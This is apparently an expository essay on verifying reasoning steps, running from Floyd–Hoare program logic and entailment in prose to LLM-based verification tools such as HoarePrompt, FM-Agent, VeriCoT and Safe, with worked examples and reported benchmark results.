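Premise 1 is plausible because checkers who could decide for themselves what commands do could pass faulty ones. They could pass the faulty line q := 2 + q, for example, by taking it to add 1. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a related point in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, where they wrote that a proof that a program meets its specification "has value only if the specifications and the program are independently derived". If a programmer rewrites the specification whenever the program fails to meet it, a match between the two means little. Similarly, a reader who always picks the meaning that makes a step correct will never find an error.

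Premise 2 is easiest to see with an ambiguous example: "The interest rate is 10%. It rises by 5 percent. So it is now 15%." If the writer means 5 percentage points, a programmer would write the step as r := r + 5, and the condition to check is 10 + 5 = 15, which is true. If the writer means 5 percent of the current rate, the step is r := r × 1.05, and the condition is 10 × 1.05 = 15, which is false because the new rate is 10.5%. A program would contain one of these commands, but the English sentence fits both, so a careful reader would look at the context or ask the writer.

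*Natural Hoare Logic* (Poroor, 2021) proposes a way to verify programs against English commands such as "Increment the balance". Much has to be added to such a command to get a condition from it. A definition of "increment" relates the state before to the state after: for every account, the new balance is the old balance plus 1, although a customer might have meant only one account. A separate formula connects the word "balance" to a variable in the program. The parser picks the most probable reading of the command, which may be wrong, so Poroor suggests that it paraphrase that reading and ask the user to confirm it.

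### Whether entailment is enough

Premise 2 may seem to overlook entailment, a relation every competent reader already uses. One or more claims *entail* another if the second claim cannot be false when the first claims are all true. For example, "Max is a bachelor" entails "Max is unmarried", and a checker who disagrees is mistaken. If premise 2 does overlook this relation, every prose step has a verification condition after all, namely that the earlier claims entail the new one.

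Glanzberg (2012) denies in *Logical Consequence and Natural Language* that ordinary language contains a logic, but he accepts that it contains entailments. He argues that logical consequence, strictly understood, has to hold because of the form of the sentences. "John is Bill's mother's brother's son, therefore, John is Bill's cousin" doesn't meet that standard, because it depends on what "cousin" means. To get from English to a logic, one has to decide which words count as logical, ignore the meanings of the others, and idealise a good deal in other ways. Sagi (2020) replies in *Considerations on Logical Consequence and Natural Language* that this is ordinary scientific modelling, and that logicians are modelling a consequence relation that natural language really has.

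Checking a step does not require settling this, since the inference about cousins is good on either view. The definition of entailment matters more. On the definition Sagi takes from Glanzberg, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every circumstance in which the first is true. A sentence therefore has definite entailments only if the circumstances in which it is true are definite. "It rises by 5 percent" has two readings, which are true in different circumstances. Once a reading is fixed, the step to 15% is valid or invalid regardless of what the checker thinks, but without a reading its validity is undetermined. Even "bachelor" can mean someone with a first degree, and on that reading Max's being a bachelor does not entail that he is unmarried.

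The objection limits what the argument shows. Someone can generate a condition from a prose step only by interpreting the step. Programs need an interpretation too, but the language's definition supplies it in advance for every program in that language. The interpretation of prose often comes after the step is written, one sentence at a time, and sometimes from the same person or model that judges the step.

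De Millo and colleagues raised a version of this problem against program verification, arguing that the transition from requirement to program must be informal because the requirement is informal and the program is formal. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, quote Maurer's 1979 reply that a correctness proof has one formal step and one informal step, and that neither is valid without the other. For a program, the informal step is to confirm that the specification is what the user wanted. In a prose argument, every sentence may need a similar judgement, so a longer argument has more places where the interpretation can go wrong.

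Entailment can be hard to check even between statements with definite meanings. On one influential view in philosophy, "this is water" entails "this is H₂O", but nobody could have confirmed that before modern chemistry. Floyd's conditions can be just as hard to prove.

### How mathematicians check informal proofs

Mathematicians have checked proofs in prose for more than two thousand years, mostly with success. Hoare called informal reasoning among people fluent in mathematics "extremely efficient, and remarkably reliable", though he added that simple misprints can be surprisingly hard to see. If the argument above implied that mathematicians cannot check proofs in prose, it would have to be flawed.

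De Millo and colleagues described a proof as a message that its author explains to colleagues, circulates as a draft and sends to a journal, where referees read it. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use the theorem in other proofs. Mathematicians make mistakes, and they rely on each other rather than on formal logic to correct them. This can take years. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

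In another of their cases, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had strong reason to look for a mistake in the other's, but neither could find one. A third group produced a new proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

In this case, mathematicians came to favour one answer without knowing which step of the other proof was wrong. They compared whole results, which is a different method from Floyd's. So the reliability of mathematics is only partial evidence that people can check prose one step at a time. Referees may not even try to confirm every step. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that formal correctness is secondary to mathematicians' goals in many areas.

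When mathematicians do check single steps, two of them working separately are usually checking the same thing, because words such as "even" and "divisible" have agreed definitions. Most readers of prose lack this advantage. Premise 1 requires only that the relation not depend on the checker, and a community's shared definitions can meet that requirement as well as a programming manual can.

Some philosophers go further and explain the correctness of an informal proof by a formal proof that corresponds to it. The rules of a formal system would then supply the missing relation. Tanswell objects, in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, that too many different formal proofs correspond to each informal one. For example, we could formalize the argument about n² by writing n as 2k and squaring it, or by noting that n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 4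 and checking the square in each case. The sentence "So n² is divisible by 4" is consistent with both. The choice makes no difference to a checker if both proofs succeed, but it does if one translation of a step is valid and another is not, as with the interest rate.

De Millo and colleagues' paper argued that program verification would fail because nobody would read the long, dull proofs it requires, and because fully automatic verifiers were out of the question. They were wrong about verification's prospects, since a computer can check a proof that no person would want to read. By 2009, Asperti and colleagues could point to verified compilers, verified parts of operating systems, and a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who had written a *Letter to the Editor* about the paper, later said it made "some excellent observations" but drew the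 wrong conclusions about verification. The paper's observation about the informal transition still holds.

### A chess move, a key, a tax rule and a diagnosis

Prose varies widely in how precisely its meaning is fixed before anyone checks it. In chess, "the rook on a1 moves to a5" works like a program command. The state is the position on the board, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has moved, which affects castling. The rules of the game are the transition relation. If White is to move, the squares from a2 to a5 are empty, and the move doesn't expose White's king, then afterwards the rook is on a5, a1 is empty, and it is Black's turn. "The knight takes the pawn" may fit two moves, but a checker can treat it as a nondeterministic choice and require the postcondition to hold after both.

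A simple story can work this way too: "Ana has the key. She gives it to Ben. He puts it in the drawer." The state needs only one variable, the key's location, whose value is a person or a place. The second sentence sets it to Ben and the third sets it to the drawer. Here claims do stop being true, since "Ana has the key" is false by the end. The rules are less complete than in chess. If Carla opens the drawer an hour later, readers will expect the key to be there, because they assume that nothing changes unless the story mentions it. This is only a convention, which a detective novel may break, whereas a programming language's definition guarantees that variables keep their values unless a command changes them.

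Van Eijck and de Vries (1992) turned such stories into actual programs in *Dynamic Interpretation and Hoare Deduction*. Their translation of "A man walked in. He sat down. Another man walked in" goes roughly as follows:

```
choose a man v1;  test that v1 walked in;  test that v1 sat down;
choose a man v2 other than v1;  test that v2 walked in
```

The choices are nondeterministic, since any man who passes the tests will do. Van Eijck and de Vries gave Hoare-style rules for this language and proved them sound and complete. Before applying the rules to English, they numbered the words to show that "he" is the man who walked in. Even then, some sentences have two readings. "Every man who has a dime will put it in the parking meter" presumably requires only one dime from each man, however many he has. "Every visitor who has a dog must keep it on a lead" has the same grammar but covers all of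 a visitor's dogs.

Tax rules are definite on some points and not on others. Suppose that anyone who spends more than half the year in a country is a resident, and that residents pay 20% of their income above 10,000. A chain of thought might run: "Maria spent 183 days here, so she is a resident. She earned 25,000, so she owes 3,000." The second step is arithmetic, since 20% of 15,000 is 3,000. The first is correct in an ordinary year, when half the year is 182.5 days, but wrong in a leap year, when it is exactly 183. It also depends on whether the day she arrived counts. If the law doesn't define this, a court may have to decide, possibly years after Maria files her return. The checker can't just pick an answer, and it may have no way to find the right one.

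A step can have a definite meaning and still be invalid, as in this medical diagnosis: "The patient has a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in the lungs, so she has pneumonia." The premises give the conclusion inductive support but don't entail it, because other illnesses can cause the same signs. A *hidden premise* is a claim that a step needs but that is neither stated earlier nor supplied by the stated justification. This step would be valid with the hidden premise that everyone with these signs has pneumonia, but that premise is false.

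The doctor could conclude instead that the patient probably has pneumonia. To check that, a checker would have to know which patients to compare her with, since pneumonia is more common in some groups than others. A clear X-ray might then lead the doctor to withdraw the diagnosis, although nothing about the patient has changed. This cannot happen with entailment, where adding premises never makes a valid step invalid. Because later evidence can undermine the diagnosis, a checker who approves it at one point cannot simply rely on it for the rest of the argument.

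Whether a text has states and transitions depends on whether people have settled what each step does before they check it, not on whether it is written in code or English. Chess moves and simple stories have states and transitions even when they are written in English. But a line of pseudocode that reads "sort the results sensibly" has no transition relation until someone decides what "sensibly" means.

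### Four combinations of step and assertion

Methods for checking a model's work differ in whether the step is code or prose and in whether the assertion is a formula or a sentence. When both are formal, a model can help without anyone having to trust it. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026), a paper about using small language models in program verification, gives the example of a program that starts with x = 0 and y = 100. It repeatedly adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is no longer positive. The task is to prove that x is then greater than y. One loop invariant that works is 5x + 3y = 300. It holds at the start, each pass adds 15 to 5x and subtracts 15 from 3y, and once y is 0 or less, x must be at least 60. Software can check all of this, so if a model proposes a wrong invariant, it only wastes time.

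In *HoarePrompt* (2025), the steps are still code, but a model describes the program's state in English after each piece of code. The method assumes that people understand each description as a definite set of program states.

*LeanSide* (2026) translates students' prose proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Translating sentences into formulas or programs is called *formalization*. The system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error, so it is not complete in Floyd's sense.

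In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) write both states and steps in prose. Each state is a list of statements, and they rely on *judge models*, which are language models asked to accept or reject a step or a whole answer. They cite Hoare's triple as an inspiration but acknowledge that such states "are not program stores" and that judge models are not proof rules.

| | The assertion is a formula | The assertion is a sentence |
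|---|---|---|
| **The step is code** | Floyd and Hoare's method; *Not All Invariants Are Equal*. The language's definition fixes what the step does, and software can check the proof. | *HoarePrompt*. The language's definition fixes what the step does, but someone has to interpret the assertion. |
| **The step is prose** | *LeanSide*. Software checks a translation, which may not match the original step. | Saldivar and Slivinski. A person or a judge model interprets both the step and the assertion. |

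## English assertions about program code

A program's assertions don't have to be formulas. *HoarePrompt* uses English sentences instead and calls the result a *natural Hoare triple*. One of its examples is a line of Python, a programming language:

{x is a full name} x = x.split()[0] {x is a first name}

The command splits the text in x at the spaces and puts the first piece back into x. If x is "Ada Lovelace" before the command, x is "Ada" afterwards. In this combination from the table above, the step is code and the assertions are English sentences, so only the two assertions need interpreting.

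### Whether "Mao" is a first name

Chinese and Hungarian names put the family name first. If x is "Mao Zedong", the command leaves "Mao", the family name. If "first name" means given name, this is a counterexample and the triple is false. If it means the name that comes first, the triple is true for every name, because the command always returns the first word. Running the command determines the value of x, but whether that value is a first name depends on which meaning is intended.

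Someone who means "given name" can repair the triple by narrowing the precondition to "x is a full name whose first word is the person's whole given name". This was an unstated premise of the original. The narrower precondition excludes Mao Zedong and Mary Ann Evans, whose given name the command would shorten to "Mary". But the rest of the program must then guarantee that x is such a name, which is difficult if its users come from many countries.

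The other repair is to weaken the postcondition to "x is the first word of the old x". This is true for any text with at least one word, and a programmer could easily write it as a formula. But it covers less of what the user cares about. If a letter must greet people by their first names, someone still has to decide whether the first word is good enough.

*HoarePrompt* treats the looseness of English as an advantage because a model can describe the code in the same terms as the requirement. This makes the two easier to compare, but the description can match the requirement word for word even when the program wrongly writes "Dear Mao".

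### How a model writes the assertions

*HoarePrompt* presents a method for deciding whether a program meets a requirement written in English. A model first reads the requirement and writes a precondition. For a function that should return the num-th Fibonacci number, it writes "num is a non-negative integer". The model then receives this precondition with a piece of the code and predicts what will be true after that piece runs. This prediction becomes the precondition for the next piece.

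The model should predict the *strongest postcondition*, the most precise description of the states the code can reach. For example, if x = 3 and the program runs x := x + 1, then x > 0 is a true postcondition but x = 4 is the strongest. Floyd's rule for assignments also works forward from the state before the code, but it computes the postcondition. The model samples a postcondition, so it may give a different one next time, and no rule checks it.

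At an if statement, the model adds the condition to the precondition of one branch and its negation to the precondition of the other. It writes a postcondition for each branch and then merges the two. Hoare-style rules treat branches the same way, but with assertions in formal logic instead of English.

Loops are harder. In one example, a loop computes the smallest difference between the first element of a list and any other element. A model asked directly what the loop does answered that it finds the smallest difference between consecutive elements. *HoarePrompt* therefore writes out the first three passes as separate pieces of code and obtains a triple for each. It gives the model these triples as examples and asks for the postcondition of the whole loop. The model answered correctly with three examples but repeated its mistake with only one.

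Applied to Hoare's division program, the method would produce something like this:

| After pass | r | q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − y | 1 |
| 2 | x − 2y | 2 |
| 3 | x − 3y | 3 |

The pattern is r = x − y·q, which is Hoare's loop invariant in another form. Hoare also proved that another pass preserves it. *k-induction*, the established technique that inspired *HoarePrompt*, requires a similar proof. It checks a property for the first k passes, then proves that if the property holds for any k consecutive passes, it holds for the next. *HoarePrompt* keeps the k passes but replaces the proof with the model's guess. If a loop behaves differently from the tenth pass on, the three examples won't show it.

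Finally, the method inserts the descriptions into the program as comments and asks a model whether the annotated program meets the requirement. The model gives one verdict on the whole program, whereas Floyd's checker proves a separate condition for each command. In pilot tests, comments on every state improved the main score by about 20% over a plain step-by-step prompt, but comments only at important points, such as after loops and returns, improved it by 62%. The single verdict may explain why fewer comments worked better. Extra assertions make each check in a Floyd-style proof smaller, but a model that has to judge everything at once may overlook the important ones.

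### The largest product of a sublist

The paper's main example is a program that should find the largest product of any sublist, meaning any run of neighbouring elements. The usual algorithm goes through the list once. At each element it computes the largest product of a sublist that ends there, and it updates a record of the best product so far. In the faulty program, the line that updates the record has the wrong indentation. Python uses indentation to show what belongs to a loop, so the update happens only once, after the loop:

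```
for each element of the list:
    find the largest product ending at this element
update the best product so far
```

For the list 1, 5, 0, 2, the right answer is 5. The faulty program returns 2, because every longer sublist that ends at the last element includes the 0. The fault is visible in the generated description of the loop, where the result covers only sublists ending at the final element.

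The researchers tried six prompts, with ten responses to each, at temperature 0.5. The table shows how often four models reported the bug:

| Model | Without annotations | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-70B | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 15% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 11.7% |

The three larger models improved a lot. Qwen2.5-7B still missed the bug in most attempts, and at temperature 1.5 the annotations barely helped it (5 detections in 60 instead of 4). But all of these attempts used one faulty program, so a model that called every program faulty would have scored 100%. Testing whether annotations help models distinguish correct programs from faulty ones would also require correct programs.

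### 645 contest programs

The main benchmark for *HoarePrompt* consists of 645 solutions to problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The contests all took place in the first half of 2024, after many models' training data ended, so the models are less likely to have memorised the solutions. The benchmark includes 322 solutions that failed the site's own tests. Many of these were someone's last failed attempt before a correct one, so their mistakes tend to be subtle.

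The paper scores each method by its Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random guessing. The average score over the four models was 0.22 with the method and 0.14 with a prompt that only asks the model to reason step by step. This is the paper's headline improvement of 61%, but 0.22 is still much closer to random guessing than to a perfect score.

The average improvement came from rejecting fewer correct programs. With the annotations, the models accepted about 71% of the correct programs, up from about 60%. They became slightly worse at catching bugs, accepting 50% of the faulty programs, up from 46%. Llama3.1-70B, which found the bug in the product program every time, accepted 69% of the benchmark's faulty programs. In some of the failures, the annotations were right, but the model ignored them because the code looked so much like the problem description.

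The method used about 64 times as many tokens as the step-by-step prompt. With Qwen2.5-72B, it used 196 million tokens instead of 3.2 million. Without the three-pass treatment of loops, it used about six times as many tokens as the prompt and still scored 28% higher.

These models are now old, but a more recent study supports English over generated formulas. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the English method to C programs and compared it with a pipeline in which a model writes a formal specification and software tries to prove that the program meets it. The English method was better at predicting whether a program meets its requirement, partly because the pipeline counts a program as incorrect whenever the proof fails, and with the basic prompt the pipeline verified only 18% of the correct programs.

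Another problem was that 185 of the formal specifications, across three models, accepted a faulty program, even though the models had been given the requirement as well as the code. Of these, 74 were too weak to exclude the bug, and the other 111 described the faulty behaviour as if it were intended.

### Specifications from callers

A specification is less likely to copy a bug if it comes from somewhere other than the faulty code. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, apply this idea to systems of up to 143,000 lines. Their tool, FM-Agent, works on one function at a time. A function is a named piece of a program that other pieces, its callers, can run. The values each caller passes to the function and the way it uses the result are evidence of what the function should do. A model uses this evidence along with background documents and the function's own code.

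One of the systems is a C compiler written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. It contains a function that checks whether a word is a reserved keyword in C. To save time, the function rejects any word whose first character is not on a list of 16. The word "nullptr" is a keyword in recent versions of C, but n is not on the list, so the function rejects it. When a model wrote the specification from the function's code, it included the list as a rule. It wrote that the function should recognise the keywords of every C standard from C89 to C23 when it used the code that calls the function.

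FM-Agent then reasons through the function in English. At the early rejection, it infers that the word does not start with one of the 16 characters and that the function returns "none". The specification allows "none" only for words that are not keywords. The inferred statement does not imply that the word meets this condition, so FM-Agent reports a suspected bug.

If a function has several callers, FM-Agent has to combine their expectations. In the formula Ding and colleagues give for this, the new precondition is that at least one caller's precondition holds, and the new postcondition is that all the callers' postconditions hold. Any function that meets this specification will satisfy every caller, but the specification can be stricter than necessary. Suppose one caller passes positive numbers and needs the result 1, while another passes negative numbers and needs −1. The formula then requires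 a result that is both 1 and −1, though a function that returns the sign of its input would satisfy both callers. Ding and colleagues say that the formula only illustrates the idea, and that in practice a model merges the English descriptions and may have to deal with conflicts.

FM-Agent follows Hoare more closely on loops than *HoarePrompt* does. A model first writes a postcondition for the loop, then looks for an invariant that would prove the postcondition by Hoare's loop rule. If the model can't find one, it tries another postcondition. But a model usually judges whether the invariant meets the rule's conditions.

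### How well models reason about code in English

Ding and colleagues use a small experiment to justify relying on a model. They generated three random inputs for each function in VerusBench, a collection of Rust programs. Nearly all the functions contained loops, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, correctly predicted 438 of the 444 outputs (98.6%).

Predicting an output is easier than writing a postcondition, however, because a prediction concerns one input and a postcondition has to cover all of them. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested both skills in five models, using pairs of programs that always produce the same output as each other. Qwen3.8-27B predicted both outputs correctly for more than 90% of the pairs. When it had to prove the programs equivalent, with formulas that software could check, it succeeded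 on only 36% at the first attempt, the lowest rate of the five models.

The same study includes a correct answer supported by a false English assertion. Two programs draw the Mandelbrot set one pixel at a time. Both reset x and y to 0 between pixels, but the original program does this at the end of a pixel and the faster version does it at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but it argued that x and y are equal in the two programs at the start of every pass through the outer loop. In one run, x goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 5 during the first pixel. At the start of the second pass, x is 0 in the original program and still 5 in the faster one.

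This claim is false even though its words, unlike "first name", are clear. When the researchers asked for a proof in formulas, Opus eventually produced a correct invariant with separate cases for the first pixel, the moments between pixels and the end. Models asked to check individual claims about pieces of code also missed errors, accepting 27 of 411 claims (6.6%) that a solver, software that checks logical formulas, had shown to be false.

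FM-Agent can also use a solver, but only for conditions that are precise enough. To test this, a model translates the English condition into a formula and looks for *uninterpreted functions*, which are symbols the formula uses without defining. "r is less than y" becomes `r < y`, which has none. "The results are in a sensible order" might become `sensible(results)`, where `sensible` is undefined. A solver could prove very little about such a formula, so FM-Agent discards it and continues in English.

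This test works only if the translation preserves the vagueness. A model might translate "x is a first name" as first_name(x), leaving first_name undefined, and FM-Agent would correctly treat the condition as vague. But the model might instead choose one reading, without flagging the choice, and write that x is the first word of the old x. That formula is precise, so it passes the test, and the solver then confirms the triple for "Mao Zedong".

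### Running tests to confirm a suspected bug

Since a model's reasoning may be wrong, FM-Agent tries to confirm each suspected bug by running the program. A model writes a test for the whole system, and FM-Agent runs it and examines the result. If ten attempts fail to trigger the bug, FM-Agent marks it as unconfirmed and doesn't report it. For the keyword function, the model wrote a four-line C program that uses "nullptr", which the compiler failed to recognise.

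A test is only useful if its expected output is right, and models often get this wrong. In the experiments for *HoarePrompt*, a rival method that judged programs by model-written tests and expected outputs accepted only about 7% of the correct programs. FM-Agent avoids this problem where it can by comparing the system being tested with an established one. It ran its test programs through GCC, a widely used C compiler, and compared its database results with those of DuckDB.

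The tool confirmed 522 new bugs in four systems that AI coding tools had written. There were 339 in a compiler, 141 in a deep learning framework, 23 in an operating system and 19 in a database engine. Developers had already tested at least three of the systems thoroughly. The run took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens. A simplified version, which wrote each specification from the function's own code and asked a model directly whether the code met it, found only 57 bugs in the compiler. Since this version changed both the source of the specifications and the method of checking, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the callers and how much from the Hoare-style reasoning.

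The method found 522 real bugs, but Ding and colleagues do not report how many suspected bugs failed confirmation, so readers can't tell how often the English reasoning wrongly reports a bug.

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, also had models write English specifications for functions and reason from them, but without running tests. They evaluated the method on C programs with known answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 354 of 1,616 reported errors (22%) were false alarms, and the method missed only 4 real errors. (One sentence in the paper defines these two categories the other way round, but the scoring rule and discussion fit this reading.) On programs with linked lists and similar structures, half of the reported errors were false alarms. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no mistakes on the same 2,786 tasks but gave no answer on 247.

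A model that sees only part of a program can be expected to raise false alarms. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI-generated bug report about cURL, a program for transferring data. The code obtains some text, checks that its reported length is below 40, and copies it into a space of 40 characters. According to the report, the text might not fit. This could happen if the function that supplies the text returned 40 characters with no end marker but reported a length of 20. The real function reports the right length, so there is no bug, but someone who saw only the copying code would have to guess this. A test of the whole system uses the real function, so it would not trigger the supposed error.

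Ten failed attempts to trigger a suspected bug don't prove that it doesn't exist, since it may need a very unusual input. A successful attempt is stronger evidence, but it depends on the expected output being right. For systems with no established counterpart, FM-Agent compares the actual output with the output predicted from the generated specification. If they differ, either the program or the specification could be wrong. For example, if a test enters "Mao Zedong" and the program prints "Mao", whether that is a bug depends on what "first name" means in the specification.

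## Prose steps translated into logic or code

FM-Agent's model translates assertions into formulas, but the program it checks is already code. When a model reasons in prose, the steps need translating too, and another model usually turns each one into code, a logical formula or a theorem. Software can then check the translation, but not whether it means the same as the original sentence.

### Ten pens

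A shop sells pens only in packs of three, at $2 a pack. How much does someone pay who needs ten pens? In *program-aided reasoning*, a model answers such a question by writing a program, which an interpreter then runs. The interpreter does the arithmetic, so the model can't make a slip in it, and the programming language's definition fixes what every line does. For the pens, a model might write:

```
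pens = 10
cost = pens / 3 * 2
assert 3 * cost == 2 * pens
```

The last line checks the cost against a price of $2 for every three pens. The assertion passes, and the cost is $6.67 to the nearest cent. If we ignore rounding, a Hoare-style proof would also succeed for any number of pens, because the assignment rule reduces the assertion to 3 × (pens / 3 × 2) = 2 × pens, which is always true. But the right answer is $8, because the buyer has to buy four whole packs.

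The assertion passes because it contains the same misreading as the program. Someone who had noticed the words "only in packs" would have asserted that the number of packs is the smallest whole number for which 3 × packs is at least 10. The program fails this test because its answer is 3⅓ packs. An answer of 4 passes, since 3 × 4 is 12 and 3 × 3 is only 9. This assertion has to come from the question rather than the faulty code, though a second model given only the question may misread it in the same way.

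Running a program also checks only one case. A program can confirm that 471 is divisible by 3 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3, but a chain of thought may rely on the general rule that a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule as an example of a claim easier to express in Lean than in a general-purpose language such as Python.

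### Charlie's benefits

Many reasoning steps in law or medicine aren't calculations. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates such steps into first-order logic, which has symbols for "and", "not", "every" and "some", and checks the formulas with a solver. One example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. Under the rule in an accompanying document, children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

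VeriCoT keeps a growing list of accepted formulas. For each step in the model's chain of thought, it does the following:

1. A model translates the step into a formula. It uses the symbols from earlier steps where possible and adds new ones where necessary. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step *untranslatable*.
2. The solver tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the new one. If so, VeriCoT reports a *contradiction*.
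3. The solver tests whether the accepted formulas entail the new one. If so, VeriCoT accepts the step.
4. If neither is the case, a model proposes premises from the question, the document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and discards any that contradict the accepted formulas. If the remaining premises and the accepted formulas together entail the step, VeriCoT adds both the premises and the step to its list. Otherwise it marks the step *ungrounded*.
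5. A judge model can then assess the premises. It compares a premise from the document with the text, and decides whether a premise from common sense is acceptable.

To test for entailment, the solver searches for a situation in which the accepted formulas are true and the new formula is false. This would be a counterexample in much the same sense as Floyd's. Charlie's case goes like this:

| Step | Formula | Premise that VeriCoT adds |
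|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birth_year(Charlie) = 2005, Charlie lives with Bob, and Bob is his parent | the same claims, from the question |
| He is at most 18 in 2023. | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | for every person x and year y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birth_year(x), from common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | for every x, if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then qualifies(x) | the same rule for ages under 21, from the document |
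| So Charlie qualifies in 2023. | qualifies(Charlie) | none |

The second step follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the third because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21.

Suppose the second step were "Charlie is at most 15". Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the commonsense premise. But this premise only sets an upper limit of 18, so if Charlie were 14, both claims would be true. The step would be ungrounded by the method's own definitions, unless the model supplied a lower limit for his age. The step fails either way, but a model trying to correct it would get the wrong explanation.

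The last formula doesn't mention the year, which is harmless here because every step concerns 2023. But suppose the chain of thought continued with "He will also qualify in 2030", when Charlie will be at least 24. If the model translated this as qualifies(Charlie) again, the solver would accept it immediately.

### How many chains pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. ProofWriter consists of small puzzles with facts and rules, BioASQ of biomedical questions, and SARA of questions about tax law:

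| Dataset | Correct answers, all chains | Chains that passed | Correct answers, chains that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

A chain that passes is more likely to have the right answer, by 18 percentage points on ProofWriter but only 3 on BioASQ. The last column, which the paper calls precision, measures whether final answers are correct. It doesn't show how many accepted steps were valid, since a chain can reach the right answer through a bad step.

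Most chains fail VeriCoT's checks, including more than four-fifths of the chains with correct answers on the tax questions. Some of these may contain real errors, but VeriCoT also rejects steps because a translation fails or because the model doesn't find the right premises. Chains failed most often because a step was judged ungrounded.

When VeriCoT sent its findings back to the model and asked for a revised chain, the share of chains that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. Answer accuracy changed little, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising from 80.0% to 81.4% on SARA, so the revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to verify.

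VeriCoT can also select training examples. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on chains of thought from Claude. The model answered 47.3% of the ProofWriter questions correctly when trained on randomly chosen chains, and 51.1% when trained on chains that had passed VeriCoT's checks. On BioASQ the figures were 78.5% and 79.7%. The researchers attribute the gain to the larger share of correct answers among the chains that passed. Further training on pairs of chains, one that had passed and one that had failed, raised the pass rate by about 4 points on both datasets but changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

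### Premises chosen to fit the step

A program's verification condition is fixed before anyone tries to prove it, so the checker can't add a premise if the proof fails. VeriCoT, by contrast, checks whether a step follows and, if it doesn't, prompts a model for a premise that would make it follow.

Such a premise always exists. If A is already on the list and the next step is B, the premise "if A, then B" is enough to derive B, and it passes the test for contradictions whenever B does. In the earlier pneumonia diagnosis, a model could supply the false premise that everyone with these symptoms has pneumonia. Nothing in the patient's file contradicts it, so the solver would accept the step.

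Programmers also look for assertions that make a proof succeed, such as loop invariants. But an invariant must meet its own verification conditions, and a false one would fail them. A premise in VeriCoT only has to be consistent with the formulas already accepted, which is a much easier requirement to meet.

The search for premises also makes the method usable. Without it, only 3.3% of the ProofWriter chains, 2.9% of the BioASQ chains and 0.6% of the SARA chains passed. A list of premises helps human readers too, because they can reject "everyone with these symptoms has pneumonia" when they see it listed more easily than they can notice on their own that the diagnosis depends on it.

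The premises still have to be assessed. In the tax questions, a judge model found that the text supported 93.5% of the premises from documents, but it considered only 83.9% of the commonsense premises acceptable. The judge reads these premises in prose, as the judge models in Saldivar and Slivinski's Theoria read whole steps, so its assessments lack the solver's precision. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that the translated chain follows from its premises but "cannot guarantee that the NL CoT or the premises are correct" (NL CoT is the natural-language chain of thought).

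Unsupported assumptions are a general problem for models that reason about legal texts. *Know Your Limits* compares ways of deciding whether a claim follows from a contract. Letting a model do the formal reasoning itself was the most accurate method, but models often relied on assumptions that weren't in the contract. Translating the text for a solver led to stricter and more cautious verdicts.

### Mathematics one step at a time

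A checker of mathematics has less need to invent premises, because proof assistants such as Lean come with large libraries of proved theorems. Liu and colleagues' system, Safe, has a model translate each step into a Lean theorem, with the earlier claims as premises and the new claim as the conclusion. In one of their examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a reduction of 60%, and a model concludes that the original price was $36. The theorem is:

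if sale = 14.40 and sale = 0.4 × original, then original = 36.

An automated prover, itself a language model, then tries up to 16 times to write a proof, and Lean checks each attempt. A successful proof shows that the step follows from these two equations. The translator has already turned "60% off" into a factor of 0.4, a conversion that a careless reader would get wrong. If the translator had used 0.6 instead, the original price would be $24, and Lean would accept a proof of that too.

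Liu and colleagues collected 43,652 steps from solutions to 500 competition problems. A model translated 30,809 of them (71%) into valid Lean theorems, and a prover proved 25,017 of these. When another model compared the theorems with the original steps, it rated 18.6% a poor match. A failed proof can therefore mean that the step is wrong, that the translation is wrong or that the prover wasn't good enough. The proved steps were only moderately good evidence about the final answer, since 56.7% of them came from solutions with the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proofs failed.

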